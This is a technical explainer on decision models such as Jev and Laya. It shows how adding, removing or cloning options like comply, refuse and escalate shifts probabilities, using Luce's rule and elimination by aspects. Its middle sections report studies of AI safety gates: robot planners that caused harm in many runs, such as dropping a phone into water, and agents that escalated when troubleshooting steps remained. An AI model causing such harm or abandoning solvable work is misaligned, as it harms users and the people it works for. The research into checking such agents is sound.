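# How the list of available actions changes an AI model's probability of complying, refusing or escalating

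## Models that choose from a list of actions

A decision model is an AI model that reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. Developers also sell these as "System One" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Software uses them for small choices that come up thousands of times a day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical cases: whether to flag an e-mail as spam, which of five tools an AI agent should use, and whether a generated response is safe to display.

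In some of these uses, the listed answers are actions. An assistant that receives a request might comply, refuse, or escalate, which means passing the decision to a person or a higher authority. The developer writes the list and can lengthen, shorten or reorder it without changing the model. Because the probabilities must add up to one, adding an action with a probability above zero lowers the combined probability of the others. How much each probability changes, and whether it should, matters to anyone who lets software act on a probability of refusal.

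### One call and its answer

Suppose an employee asks an office AI assistant to forward a client's contract to a private e-mail address. The software around the assistant sends a decision model three inputs: a text, a question and an option list. The text contains the request and any context the developer includes, such as the company's rule on client documents. The question is "What should the assistant do with this request?" The option list is the set of answers the caller allows, which here are comply, refuse and escalate. Suppose the model returns probabilities of 0.20 for comply, 0.60 for refuse and 0.20 for escalate. The example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

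Jev, the first product sold under the System One name, can choose from a list of options that the caller supplies. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a call works. The caller sends a "state", which can be plain text or structured data, and one or more questions about it. A Choice question has up to 255 options, each with a short name and an optional description. Jev returns the selected option, a probability for every option and a separate confidence value. The other two question types are Score, which places the state on a rubric of 2 to 10 levels, and Noul, which gives the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. Jev answers each question in a request independently.

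The confidence value, which is easy to mistake for a probability, is calculated from the number of options, K, and the highest probability among them, p. Deußer and colleagues take the formula from Jev's documentation: (K × p − 1) / (K − 1). The value runs from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1. The office request has three options and a highest probability of 0.60, so its confidence is 0.40. With only two options, the same 0.60 would give a confidence of 0.20. A developer who sets a cut-off on confidence therefore has to reset it whenever the number of options changes.

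The application's code, not the model, acts on the answer, usually by one of two rules. The simpler rule takes the option with the highest probability, which in the office case means refusing. The other compares a probability with a threshold the developer chose. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* illustrates the second rule with a customer-service program. The program queries Jev on whether a customer is requesting a refund, and makes a follow-up query about which form of repayment the customer prefers only if the confidence exceeds, say, 85%.

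If the office developer had required a probability of at least 0.85 before any automatic action, the software would have left the request to a person instead of forwarding the contract or refusing. The same three probabilities lead to a refusal under one rule and an escalation under the other. Escalation can be an option on the list, where it shares the total probability with comply and refuse, or a fallback in the code for cases where no option scores high enough. Box, a document-storage company, uses a fallback. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reproduces a customer statement in which a Box executive says the company sends "lower-confidence cases to reviewers".

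Option lists can be compared using the odds of one option against another, which are the ratio of the two options' probabilities. In the office case, the odds of refuse against comply are 0.60 / 0.20, or 3 to 1, and the odds of escalate against comply are 1 to 1. Odds here always compare two listed options, whereas gambling odds usually compare one outcome with all the others combined, which for refuse would give 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats. Odds of 3 to 1 are about 1.10 nats, even odds are 0, and the odds of comply against refuse, 1 to 3, are about −1.10. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and subtracting one divides them by the same factor, whatever the starting odds.

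### The products, and two things that resemble them

TypeSafe, a San Francisco company, released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, according to *Jev CEO* (AI Engineer, 2026), a conference profile of the company. TypeSafe's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, previously worked at OpenAI on the methods that taught language models to follow instructions. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) counted 1,865 public code repositories that developers created using Jev in the week after its release.

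OpenAI followed within weeks with its Decisions API, a service that lets other programs call a decision model. It released a limited preview on 29 September, opened a public beta on 6 October and made the service generally available on 22 October. OpenAI's announcement, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), describes the service as focusing an existing language model, GPT-6 Luna, on "questions with bounded answers". OpenAI's head of API told TechCrunch that the company had retuned Luna for the purpose and that response times in some tasks fell from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*.

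*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of legal citations, tests Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Perplexity's pplx-decider. It also mentions Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters and downloadable weights, and a community index that tracks more than 170 decision models. Prices are low enough that a developer can call a decision model before almost any step of a program. When Deußer and colleagues tested Jev, it cost 0.042 dollars per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they ran 346,009 requests for less than ten dollars.

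An ordinary language model can produce the same kind of answer through a prompt readout. The developer lists all the options in the prompt, gives each a code such as A, B or C, and instructs the model to reply with only a code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the codes. Dividing each code's probability by the total for all the codes makes them add up to one. Deußer and colleagues did this with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Before the division, the median total probability on the valid codes was 0.997 and 1.000 respectively, so dividing typically changed the probabilities very little.

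According to Demir's review of the field, open projects have found that such readouts already behave much like a decision model, and that light further training closes most of the remaining gap. Commercial products add training aimed at the probabilities themselves and an interface that restricts answers to a set form. Their internals differ, and Jev's are unpublished.

A chatbot can refuse any message in its own words, without being given refusal as an option. It can also comply in part or ask what the user means. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) compares existing language models with Jev and includes refusals, along with code and hallucinations, among the forms that generated text can take. A decision model can return only the options the caller listed. If "refuse" is missing from the list, the model cannot refuse, and if "ask for clarification" is missing, it has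 to choose one of the other options even when a request is ambiguous.

Demir's experiment includes a refusal from outside the list. Its six text-generating models had to pick a court's holding from the same options as the decision models. One provider's content filter rejected a passage from a criminal case, so the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 in one condition cover 5,313 items instead of 5,314. Because that refusal was not a listed option, it was not assigned a probability or weighed against the options that were.

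### Gates and action pickers

Choosing actions is a common use of decision models, though not the main one. Ling and colleagues examined 2,170 public projects that use Jev and found that 31% used it to select actions, while 77% used it to judge an attribute of a text. The Choice question appeared in 81% of the projects. Among projects that control games, simulations and robots, action selection made up about half of the recorded purposes. An AI agent labelled the projects, and the shares describe early enthusiasts because the sample ends one week after Jev's release.

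Some systems use a decision model to determine whether an action proposed by another AI system goes ahead. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents *JevAct*, which checks customer-service agents in this way. The agent is a language model that can book, cancel or change records. Before any such call runs, ordinary code checks the facts it can compute, such as dates and amounts. Kev, an open-source decision model fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B, then answers yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the action. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of yes is 0.05 or less. If the check fails, the agent gets the reasons and may revise its proposal at most twice. The next proposal then goes through unchecked, so *JevAct* can delay an action but cannot permanently block it.

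JevAct also checks escalations. When an agent tries to transfer the user to a human or announce that nothing more can be done, Kev judges whether any troubleshooting steps remain untried. If so, the agent has to try again. On simulated telecom support tasks, the share that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. That comparison covers the whole system, including code checks and second chances, so it does not isolate the effect of the decision model. Some escalations are correct and should be allowed. On airline tasks, the researchers turned off the hand-off check because in offline tests it had flagged 26% of the hand-offs in episodes that the agents otherwise solved.

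*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading AI models as planners for a robot arm and recorded harmful or potentially harmful outcomes in between 9% and 77% of runs, including a phone dropped into a bowl of water. To reduce the harm, the researchers added checks by a decision model, Jev by default or OpenAI's Decisions API, before the robot accepts a task, before each action, and before each operation that it cannot undo, such as opening the gripper. The decision model reads the instruction and the camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The software allows the step if the score exceeds a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Rejection at the first check ends the task, while rejection at a later check sends the planner back to find another way. The checks lowered the harm rate for every planner, and with them four of the six caused no harm in a set of 13 tasks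 on the physical robot. Speed was one reason to use a decision model, because GPT-6 Luna had needed about 20 seconds per check when writing text as usual, and each task required ten or more checks.

In both gates, the model answers a yes/no question or gives a score, and the developer's code turns that output into an action. Neither gate shows the model the list "comply, refuse, escalate". Adding another action elsewhere in the program does not change the code's threshold.

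An action picker gives the model the whole list of actions. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Jev play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores with dozens of possible commands each turn. In one case, Jev had to put a clean butter knife in a drawer, but was holding an unwashed one and had 42 commands to choose from. It gave "go to drawer 1" a probability of 0.60 and the correct command, "go to sinkbasin 1", only 0.17. The researchers then used code to work out the result of each command and wrote it beside the command, so the sink's entry mentioned cleaning the knife. With the same commands, the probability of going to the sink rose to 0.83 and that of going to the drawer fell to 0.07. Over 134 games, Jev solved 31% alone and 87% with the written outcomes.

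The odds of sink against drawer went from roughly 1 to 3.5 to roughly 12 to 1, a change of about 3.7 nats, although nobody had added or removed a command. The model also reads the descriptions of the options, so any comparison between two option lists has to keep those descriptions the same. Otherwise, readers will mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the list's length.

Office assistants and call centres are closer to the running example, but there is less public information about them. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) describes voice applications that use OpenAI's service during a call to decide whether to ask another question, route the caller to another desk or hand over to a human operator. Handing over to an operator is an escalation, but the article gives no figures on how often the choice is right.

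### What developers claim for the probabilities

To be useful, a probability of 0.60 for "refuse" must correspond to something, usually an observed frequency. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match those frequencies. For example, 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are right.

TypeSafe makes calibration its main selling point. It trains Jev with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, and Almeida writes that every answer comes with calibrated probabilities. According to AI Engineer, the goal of the training is that answers with a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time, which is calibration in the full sense. Almeida's announcement defines calibration more loosely as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". A model whose 0.9 answers were right 70% of the time and whose 0.6 answers were right 50% of the time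 would meet the looser definition but still mislead a developer who took 0.9 at face value. OpenAI describes the yes/no answer of its Decisions API as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true, and a developer will naturally take that number at face value too.

Independent evidence supports part of the claim. Deußer and colleagues found that the probabilities of Jev's Choice answers were well calibrated on their tests, which included identifying an article's topic, classifying the intent behind a bank customer's message and answering exam questions. The yes/no probabilities were less reliable when taken literally. In a small test on prompt injections (texts that try to hijack an AI system), Jev ranked attacks above harmless texts almost perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only half of the attacks. *Think Before You Act* warns that nothing guarantees the calibration of a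 decision model, and that its value "has to be tested in the agent loop".

Those tests all come with an answer key, but for actions someone has to write one first. Whether the assistant should have refused to forward the contract depends on the company's rules and on who is asking, and two managers may disagree. Once they agree on which refusals are warranted, the same standard applies. If the model assigns "refuse" a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 requests, about 60 of them should warrant refusal. If only 45 do, the model's probability of refusing is 15 percentage points too high.

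## What normalisation alone does, and when the odds should change

When a developer removes an option from a list, the remaining probabilities have to rise. The simplest account of how much each one rises is a theory of human choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It is a useful baseline for AI models because it includes only normalisation.

### Luce's choice rule

Luce's rule gives every option a positive number, its strength. The probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the list:

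P(i in S) = v_i / Σ v_j, with the sum taken over every option j in S

Here S is the option list, i is one option, and v_i is that option's strength, which has no unit. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer point out in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014) that multiplying every strength by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios matter. For the request to forward a client's contract, strengths of 1 for comply, 3 for refuse and 1 for escalate give probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20.

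The rule assumes that an option keeps its strength whatever else is on the list. To see what follows, take two options on the same list, i and k, and divide one probability by the other:

P(i in S) / P(k in S) = (v_i / Σ v_j) / (v_k / Σ v_j) = v_i / v_k

The total cancels out, so the odds of i against k do not depend on the other options. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Psychologists often test a weaker version that requires only the order of preference to stay the same, as Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) explain in their review *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. Here, IIA means constant odds.

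Economists know Luce's rule as the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats the two names as equivalent. In the logit version, each option has a score, and its strength is e raised to that score. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula softmax, and language models use it to turn scores into probabilities. Using softmax does not guarantee IIA, because a model that reads the whole list before scoring may give "refuse" a different score on a different list, which can change the odds between refusing and another option.

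### What happens at a threshold

Suppose the company has nobody on duty at night, so the developer takes escalate off the list. Under Luce's rule, the strengths of comply and refuse stay at 1 and 3, so the probability of complying rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the probability of refusing rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The odds of refusing against complying are still 3 to 1 (log-odds of 1.10 nats).

The software may still behave differently. With a threshold of 0.7, it refuses automatically at night but not during the day, when the probability is 0.60. Jev's confidence value would also rise from 0.40 to 0.50. The contract, the employee and the model's comparison of refusing with complying are unchanged.

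Removing an option with probability q divides every other probability by 1 − q, and adding an option that takes probability q multiplies the others by 1 − q. In the office case, removing escalate divides the other probabilities by 0.80, which raises each by a quarter. If refuse starts at 0.75, adding an option that takes more than about 7% of the total probability pushes refuse below 0.7.

The same arithmetic can turn a very small probability into a large one. If the model had given escalate 0.98, refuse 0.015 and comply 0.005, removing escalate would again leave refuse at 0.75. The software would then refuse, even though refuse had a probability of only 1.5% when escalate was available.

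The log-odds between two existing options are therefore a better measure than probabilities for comparing two lists, because normalisation changes only the probabilities. If the log-odds change, something other than normalisation caused it. Luce's rule also keeps the existing options in the same order, so the top option can change only if the new option becomes the top one.

### Clones

Luce's rule gives odd results when a new option means the same as an old one. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book, using an example that Rieskamp and colleagues retell. A music lover is more likely to choose a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony than one of a Debussy quartet. The shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. The two Beethoven recordings now split the listener's preference, and the Debussy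 becomes the most likely single choice. Luce's rule cannot produce this result, because under it the first Beethoven recording stays more likely than the Debussy whatever else is on the list.

Transport researchers use a version with buses. Michel Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit models*, start with a car and a bus that take equally long, so half the travellers choose each. If the researcher counts red buses and blue buses as separate options, the logit model predicts that a third of travellers will choose each option, so the car's share falls from a half to a third even though the buses differ only in colour.

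In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different rule, elimination by aspects. Each option has features, called aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. In the account by Rieskamp and colleagues, the car is convenient and both buses are environmentally friendly. A traveller who thinks of convenience takes the car, and one who thinks of the environment takes either bus. If the two aspects have equal weight, the car is still chosen half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

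The office assistant's night-time list illustrates both rules. The probability of complying starts at 0.25 and that of refusing at 0.75, and the developer then adds "decline", which means the same as "refuse". For elimination by aspects, suppose complying has the aspect "gets the employee's task done", with weight 1, and both refusals share the aspect "keeps the contract inside the company", with weight 3.

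| | Comply | Refuse | Decline | Refuse against comply | Both refusals against comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clone | 0.25 | 0.75 | not listed | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Luce's rule | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Luce's rule leaves the odds between the two original options unchanged and doubles the odds of refusing in some form. Elimination by aspects leaves the odds of refusing in some form unchanged and halves the odds of the original "refuse". Either change shifts the log-odds by about 0.69 nats, so the two rules' predictions differ clearly. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used this difference to test Jev on text classification in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, and Jev's answers fell between the two predictions. Under either rule, the probability of the original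 "refuse" drops well below 0.7, so software that checks only that option would no longer refuse automatically.

Similar options are usually not exact copies. Suppose the developer adds "decline and explain why" instead. It shares an aspect of weight 2 with "refuse", and each also has its own aspect of weight 1. "Refuse" still has a total weight of 3 against 1 for comply, so the two-option list gives 0.75 and 0.25 as before. On the longer list, the weights add up to 5, so comply gets 1/5, or 0.20. Each form of refusal gets 0.40, from its own aspect and half of the shared one. This is a smaller drop for comply than under Luce's rule, which gives 0.14. If the two refusals had no aspect in common, elimination by aspects would give the same result as Luce's rule. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) prove more generally that the multinomial logit model is a special case of elimination by aspects.

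Wording alone does not show whether two options are duplicates. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other leaves the probability of every remaining option unchanged. This depends on who is choosing, so a red bus and a blue bus are different options for a traveller who cares about colour. To find out whether "comply with a caveat" duplicates "comply" for a given model, a developer could swap one for the other and see whether the probabilities of "refuse" and "escalate" change.

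### How a clone can change the decision

For a different request, the model returns 0.45 for comply, 0.35 for refuse and 0.20 for escalate, so software that takes the most probable option complies. The developer then adds "comply with a caveat", which takes half of comply's share. The two forms of compliance now have 0.225 each, while refuse stays at 0.35 and escalate at 0.20. The software now refuses, even though the two forms of compliance still add up to 0.45.

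Elections have the same problem when two similar candidates split the vote and a third wins. In an example from Gul and colleagues, a traveller choosing between a train and any one of three buses takes the bus with probability 0.6. When all three buses are available, the traveller takes each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4, so the train becomes the most likely choice.

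This reversal would not happen if the probabilities strictly followed Luce's rule. If the caveated version were as strong as plain compliance, the four probabilities would then be about 0.31, 0.31, 0.24 and 0.14. Plain compliance would still be tied for first, but the total for complying in some form would have risen from 0.45 to 0.62 with no new reason to comply. This inflation misleads software that adds up related options and compares the total with a threshold, whereas vote splitting misleads software that picks the top option.

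Clones also cause errors when someone infers strengths from choices. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's choices between responses. Standard versions of the method fit a scoring model that assumes Luce's rule. The paper uses a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. When each comparison contained one answer of each kind and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the scoring model correctly ranked GPT-4 higher. When each comparison contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the model could rank GPT-3.5 higher even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's answers.

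The reversal occurs because the informative answers split their share of the choices. If 70% of people want an informative answer and choose evenly among three of them, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the single short answer gets 30%. Under Luce's rule, the short answer must then be stronger than each informative one.

### Facts and actions

IIA can fail for good reasons, as cloned options show. For other options, whether IIA is the right standard depends on whether the options are facts or actions.

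Suppose a shop receives 50 messages about billing, 30 about delivery and 20 about returns, and no message is about two subjects. A model that cannot tell the messages apart should give the three subjects probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If it learns that a message is not about returns, only the other 80 messages remain possible. The probability of billing rises to 0.625 and that of delivery to 0.375, but the odds of billing against delivery stay at 5 to 3.

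This works for any list of facts of which only one can be true. The model assigns each fact a fixed probability, and shortening the list adds the information that the true fact is among those left. Conditioning on that information divides each remaining probability by their sum, which is Luce's rule with probabilities as strengths. If a model violates IIA on such a list, its probabilities are inconsistent, unless the list also provides other information about the message.

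Now suppose the office assistant receives 100 requests, and the best action is to comply with 50, refuse 30 and escalate 20. If escalation is unavailable, it should refuse those 20 as well, making 50 refusals in total. The odds of complying versus refusing should therefore fall from 5:3 to 1:1, a drop of about 0.51 nats in the log-odds.

The numbers are the same as in the shop, but ruling out "returns" there excluded 20 messages, while removing "escalate" here still leaves all 100 requests to answer. The model now takes the next-best action on the 20 that should have gone to a person.

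A model that satisfied IIA would be wrong here. If it could not tell the requests apart and was calibrated on the longer list, it would give refusal a probability of 0.30 on that list and 0.375 on the shorter one. Half the requests on the shorter list warrant refusal, so 0.375 would be 12.5 percentage points too low. If the company instead wanted the assistant to comply with those 20 requests whenever nobody could be asked, only 30 of the 100 would warrant refusal. The model would then be overconfident in refusing, by 7.5 points.

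IIA would give the right answer only if the 20 requests split in the same proportion as the other 80, with 12.5 complied with and 7.5 refused. That could happen, but there is little reason to expect it. Requests that need a second opinion usually differ from the rest, and many organisations have a rule that treats nearly all doubtful cases the same way.

Rieskamp and colleagues describe the same pattern in a car market. A luxury car and a cheap car each have half the buyers, because half the buyers care mostly about comfort and half mostly about price. When a second cheap car is introduced, it takes buyers only from the first cheap car. This changes the odds of a buyer choosing the luxury car over the first cheap one, even though every buyer still chooses consistently.

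### How far the odds may move

Economists describe such buyers with random utility models. The value, or utility, of each option varies between people or occasions, and the chooser always takes the available option with the highest utility. The pattern of variation is the same for every list. Luce's rule fits this description if the random parts of the utilities are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Kohli and Jedidi show that elimination by aspects fits it too. In the office example, the utilities vary from request to request, and each request has its own ranking of the three actions.

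If the ranking of options for each request stays the same, a new option can only take requests away from the old ones. Adding an option therefore never raises the probability of an existing one, and removing an option never lowers the probability of those that remain. Rieskamp and colleagues call this property regularity. It is a weaker requirement than constant odds.

For the contract request, comply had a probability of 0.20 and refuse 0.60 when escalate was on the list. Without escalate, neither probability may fall, so refuse must end up between 0.60 and 0.80. The odds of refuse against comply can therefore range from 1.5 to 1, if all of escalate's share goes to comply, to 4 to 1, if all of it goes to refuse. Odds outside that range cannot come from reassigning cases the model would have escalated.

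Luce's 0.75 lies inside the range, and so does the threshold of 0.7. If the company's rule is to refuse whenever nobody can be asked, the right probability of refusal is 0.80 and the night-time software should refuse automatically. If the rule is to comply and review the decision in the morning, the right probability is 0.60 and the software should not refuse automatically. Normalisation gives 0.75 under either rule, because it implicitly reassigns three-quarters of the would-be escalations to refuse and a quarter to comply.

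### When the list itself is evidence

The limits above assume that changing the list reveals nothing about the situation. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1993 why this assumption can fail for a sensible person. Someone offered an apple from a basket, who can only take it or leave it, may conclude that it is the last one and leave it to avoid being greedy. If the person could also choose another apple, the basket must contain more than one, so they can take the first apple politely. The new option gives the person a good reason to find an old one more attractive, and the resulting choice violates both regularity and IIA.

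The options given to an AI system can carry information in the same way. Suppose the developer adds "report to the security team" to the office assistant's list. A reader could infer that the company has such a team and has had trouble with leaked documents, which would make refusing the contract request more reasonable. The absence of escalate could mean that nobody is on duty, or only that the developer forgot to include it.

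The inference is sound if developers offer the security option only where leaks are common, because its presence is then evidence about the request. But if they paste the same list into every program, the option's presence isn't evidence, and a model that reacts to it is making a mistake. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by stating the relevant facts in the text. "Nobody is available to review requests before 8 a.m." is clearer than leaving out an option, and a tester can keep that sentence the same while changing the list.

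Other reactions to a list are harder to defend. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment by the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson with three cameras, one high in quality and price, one low in both and one in the middle. When people compared the cameras in pairs, they were roughly indifferent, but when they saw all three, they chose the middle one more often than either extreme. If an AI model behaved this way, adding "refuse and suspend the employee's account" to its list could make plain refusal more probable by turning it into the moderate choice. If suspension is never appropriate and its presence on the list reveals nothing about the request, there is no reason for the odds of refusing against complying to change.

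A shift in the odds is warranted if it comes from requests for which the added or removed option was the best action, or from information that the list provides, and otherwise it is not. Warranted and unwarranted shifts can look identical in the output. For example, a fall in the odds of complying against refusing from 5:3 to 1:1 is right for the 100 requests above, but would be an error for a list of message subjects.

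### A fair test

To separate them, a tester can add an option that is never the best one for any request in the test and that reveals nothing new about the situation. For the contract request, "book a meeting room" would work. Each request keeps the same best action, so the standard of the best available action requires the odds between the old options to stay the same, as IIA does. The tester therefore does not have to choose between the two standards. As in any comparison of two lists, the descriptions of the original options must also stay the same.

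Rajput and colleagues applied this logic to classification labels. They compared the correct label with its rival, here the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability, and then added a third label. In one condition, they added a news topic to a list of banking requests, where it could not be correct. In others, the added label resembled one of the original labels. An AI model reviewed a sample of 300 of these similar labels, and the researchers dropped the four it judged to be plausible correct answers. They estimated that about 15 plausible answers remained among the unchecked cases, enough to slightly inflate the measured shifts for similar labels.

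Escalate does not meet the condition, because escalation is the right action for some requests. If a tester adds it to a list of comply and refuse and the odds change, the tester cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether the model has made an error. The tester also needs to know what the assistant should do with each request that should be escalated when there is nobody to ask.

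## How the option list enters the model

Normalisation cannot change the odds between two options, so a change in the odds has to come from an earlier step. Before normalising, a model gives each option a score. It then divides the scores by a temperature, a number that controls how extreme the probabilities are, and applies softmax. The log-odds of option i against option k are therefore

(s_i − s_k) / T

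where s_i and s_k are the two scores and T is the temperature. The other options' scores do not appear. If editing the list changes the log-odds, it must have changed one of the two scores or the temperature. Current models differ in how much of the list goes into each score.

### Scoring each option alone

The simplest design scores each option separately. Kev-4B, which shares its name with the larger model that checks actions in JevAct, works this way. Given the contract request, it would compute a score for "comply" from the text, the question and that one option, then do the same for "refuse" and "escalate". Softmax would then convert the three scores into probabilities, the only step where the options affect one another.

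The inputs for "refuse" and "comply" are the same on every list, so their scores are too, and the odds of refusing rather than complying don't depend on the other options. This is Luce's rule, and when Rajput and colleagues added options to Kev-4B's lists, the odds barely changed. The design also has the rule's weaknesses. A duplicate of "refuse" gets as much probability as the original, and removing "escalate" leaves the odds of refusing rather than complying unchanged even when they should change.

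### Encoding all the options together

Laya computes its scores from one sequence that contains the entire option list. Its developer, Convai Innovations, published the weights and code, and *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) follows a request through them step by step.

The software first writes the question, the options and the text into a single sequence, with a marker token in front of each option. For the office request, the sequence would begin with "choice question: What should the assistant do with this request?" The three options would follow, each after its marker: "comply: forward the contract", "refuse: do not forward it" and "escalate: ask a manager". The employee's message would come last.

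ModernBERT-large, an encoder, turns every token into a vector of 1,024 numbers and updates the vectors in 28 layers. Each layer uses attention to update a token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far Laya can shrink, the mix draws on the whole sequence in ten layers and on only a window of 128 tokens in the other 18. By the last layer, the vector at the "refuse" marker can carry information about "comply" and "escalate" as well as about the request.

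Laya then adds a vector for the question type to the vectors at the markers. Two further layers, called the head, use attention to mix the options' vectors again. A scorer reduces each vector to a single score for its option. Finally, Laya divides the scores by a temperature and applies softmax.

Removing "escalate" can therefore change the scores of both remaining actions. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the daytime scores are 0 for comply, 1.10 for refuse and 0 for escalate, so the odds of refusing rather than complying are 3 to 1. On the night-time list, the same request might get 0.20 for comply and 0.90 for refuse. The gap is now 0.70, which lowers the odds to about 2 to 1 and makes the probability of refusing 0.67, below a threshold of 0.7. If the scores had stayed the same, normalisation would have given 0.75, which is above the threshold.

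Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) found in *Rigel-Ladon* that Laya's scores do change in this way. They converted Laya's probabilities back into score gaps, which removes the effect of the temperature. The gap between the correct option and a fixed wrong one still changed as they added options. Their options were classification labels, such as the topic of a support ticket, so applying the result to actions is an inference.

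With joint encoding, a model could usefully learn that "refuse" should replace "escalate" for some requests when "escalate" is missing, which Kev-4B's design rules out. But the same layers can also let an action that is never appropriate distort the relative odds of the others.

The order of the options matters too, because the encoder uses each marker's position. Laya's code contains an alternative "parallel" layout, which starts every option at the same position and blocks attention between options in the encoder. When Khan and L fine-tuned Laya with this layout, order effects almost disappeared. But the layout doesn't change the head, so the set of options can still influence the scores.

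### Reading the answer from a prompt

In a prompt readout, the option list is part of the prompt, and a language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the text that comes before. Adding "escalate" to the list can therefore change the probabilities of "comply" and "refuse". Most open decision models generate text and answer through option letters or deliberation, according to *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a comparison of small encoders.

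A readout can use the option names instead of codes such as A and B. A name may be several tokens long, and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole name. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, give the usual correction, which averages the log-probability over the tokens:

s_i = (1 / n_i) × ln P(name i, given the prompt)

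where n_i is the number of tokens in the name. The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose "refuse" is one token with a probability of 0.30, and "escalate to a manager" is four tokens with a total probability of 0.13. The scores are about −1.20 and −0.51, so softmax gives the longer name 0.67 and "refuse" 0.33, although the model was more than twice as likely to write "refuse". In practice, Azizi and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy whether they averaged over the whole name or used only the first token at which the names differed.

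Rajput and colleagues found that adding an option changed the odds from a Qwen3.5-4B-Base readout more than it changed Jev's. The two systems differ in training and perhaps in size, so the design may not be the only reason for the difference.

### A temperature that depends on the number of options

If two options' scores differ by 1 and the temperature is 1, the odds favor the higher-scoring option by e to 1, or 2.72 to 1. If the list has only those two options, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap divided by the temperature is 2, so the odds rise to 7.39 to 1 and the probability to 0.88.

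The released English version of Laya uses a different temperature depending on the number of options. Khan and colleagues list the settings for Choice questions. The last column of the table takes two options whose scores differ by 1 and shows the higher-scoring option's share of their combined probability at each temperature.

| Options on the list | Stored temperature | Temperature used | Share for the higher score |
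|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.63 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 11 or more | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Suppose Laya's odds of refusing rather than complying are 3 to 1 on the three-option list, and the scores of both actions never change. The odds would be 2.8 to 1 without "escalate", 6.9 to 1 with six actions on the list, and 48 to 1 with eleven. Adding the eleventh action changes the temperature enough to double the log-odds between any two actions on the list, although adding the tenth has no effect on the temperature.

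Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect software that takes the most probable action, though it can still affect software that compares a probability with a threshold.

The stored temperature for long lists is 0.1006, but the code restricts temperatures to between 0.5 and 5, so it uses 0.5. Even 0.5 makes the probabilities too extreme. On support-ticket questions with twelve options, Khan and colleagues found that the top probability averaged 95%, while accuracy was 74%. A temperature of about 2.2 best matched probability to accuracy, but they chose and tested it on the same questions, which makes the match look better than it would on new ones.

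These settings apply only to particular versions of Laya. The multilingual version uses a temperature of 1 for every list, and the version that Khan and colleagues fine-tuned uses 5 for every Choice question. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports that in another version, Laya Typed-Decisions, a table of this kind overrides the temperatures fitted during training. In its documentation, the developer advises users to treat that version's confidence as uncalibrated.

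### A shared token budget

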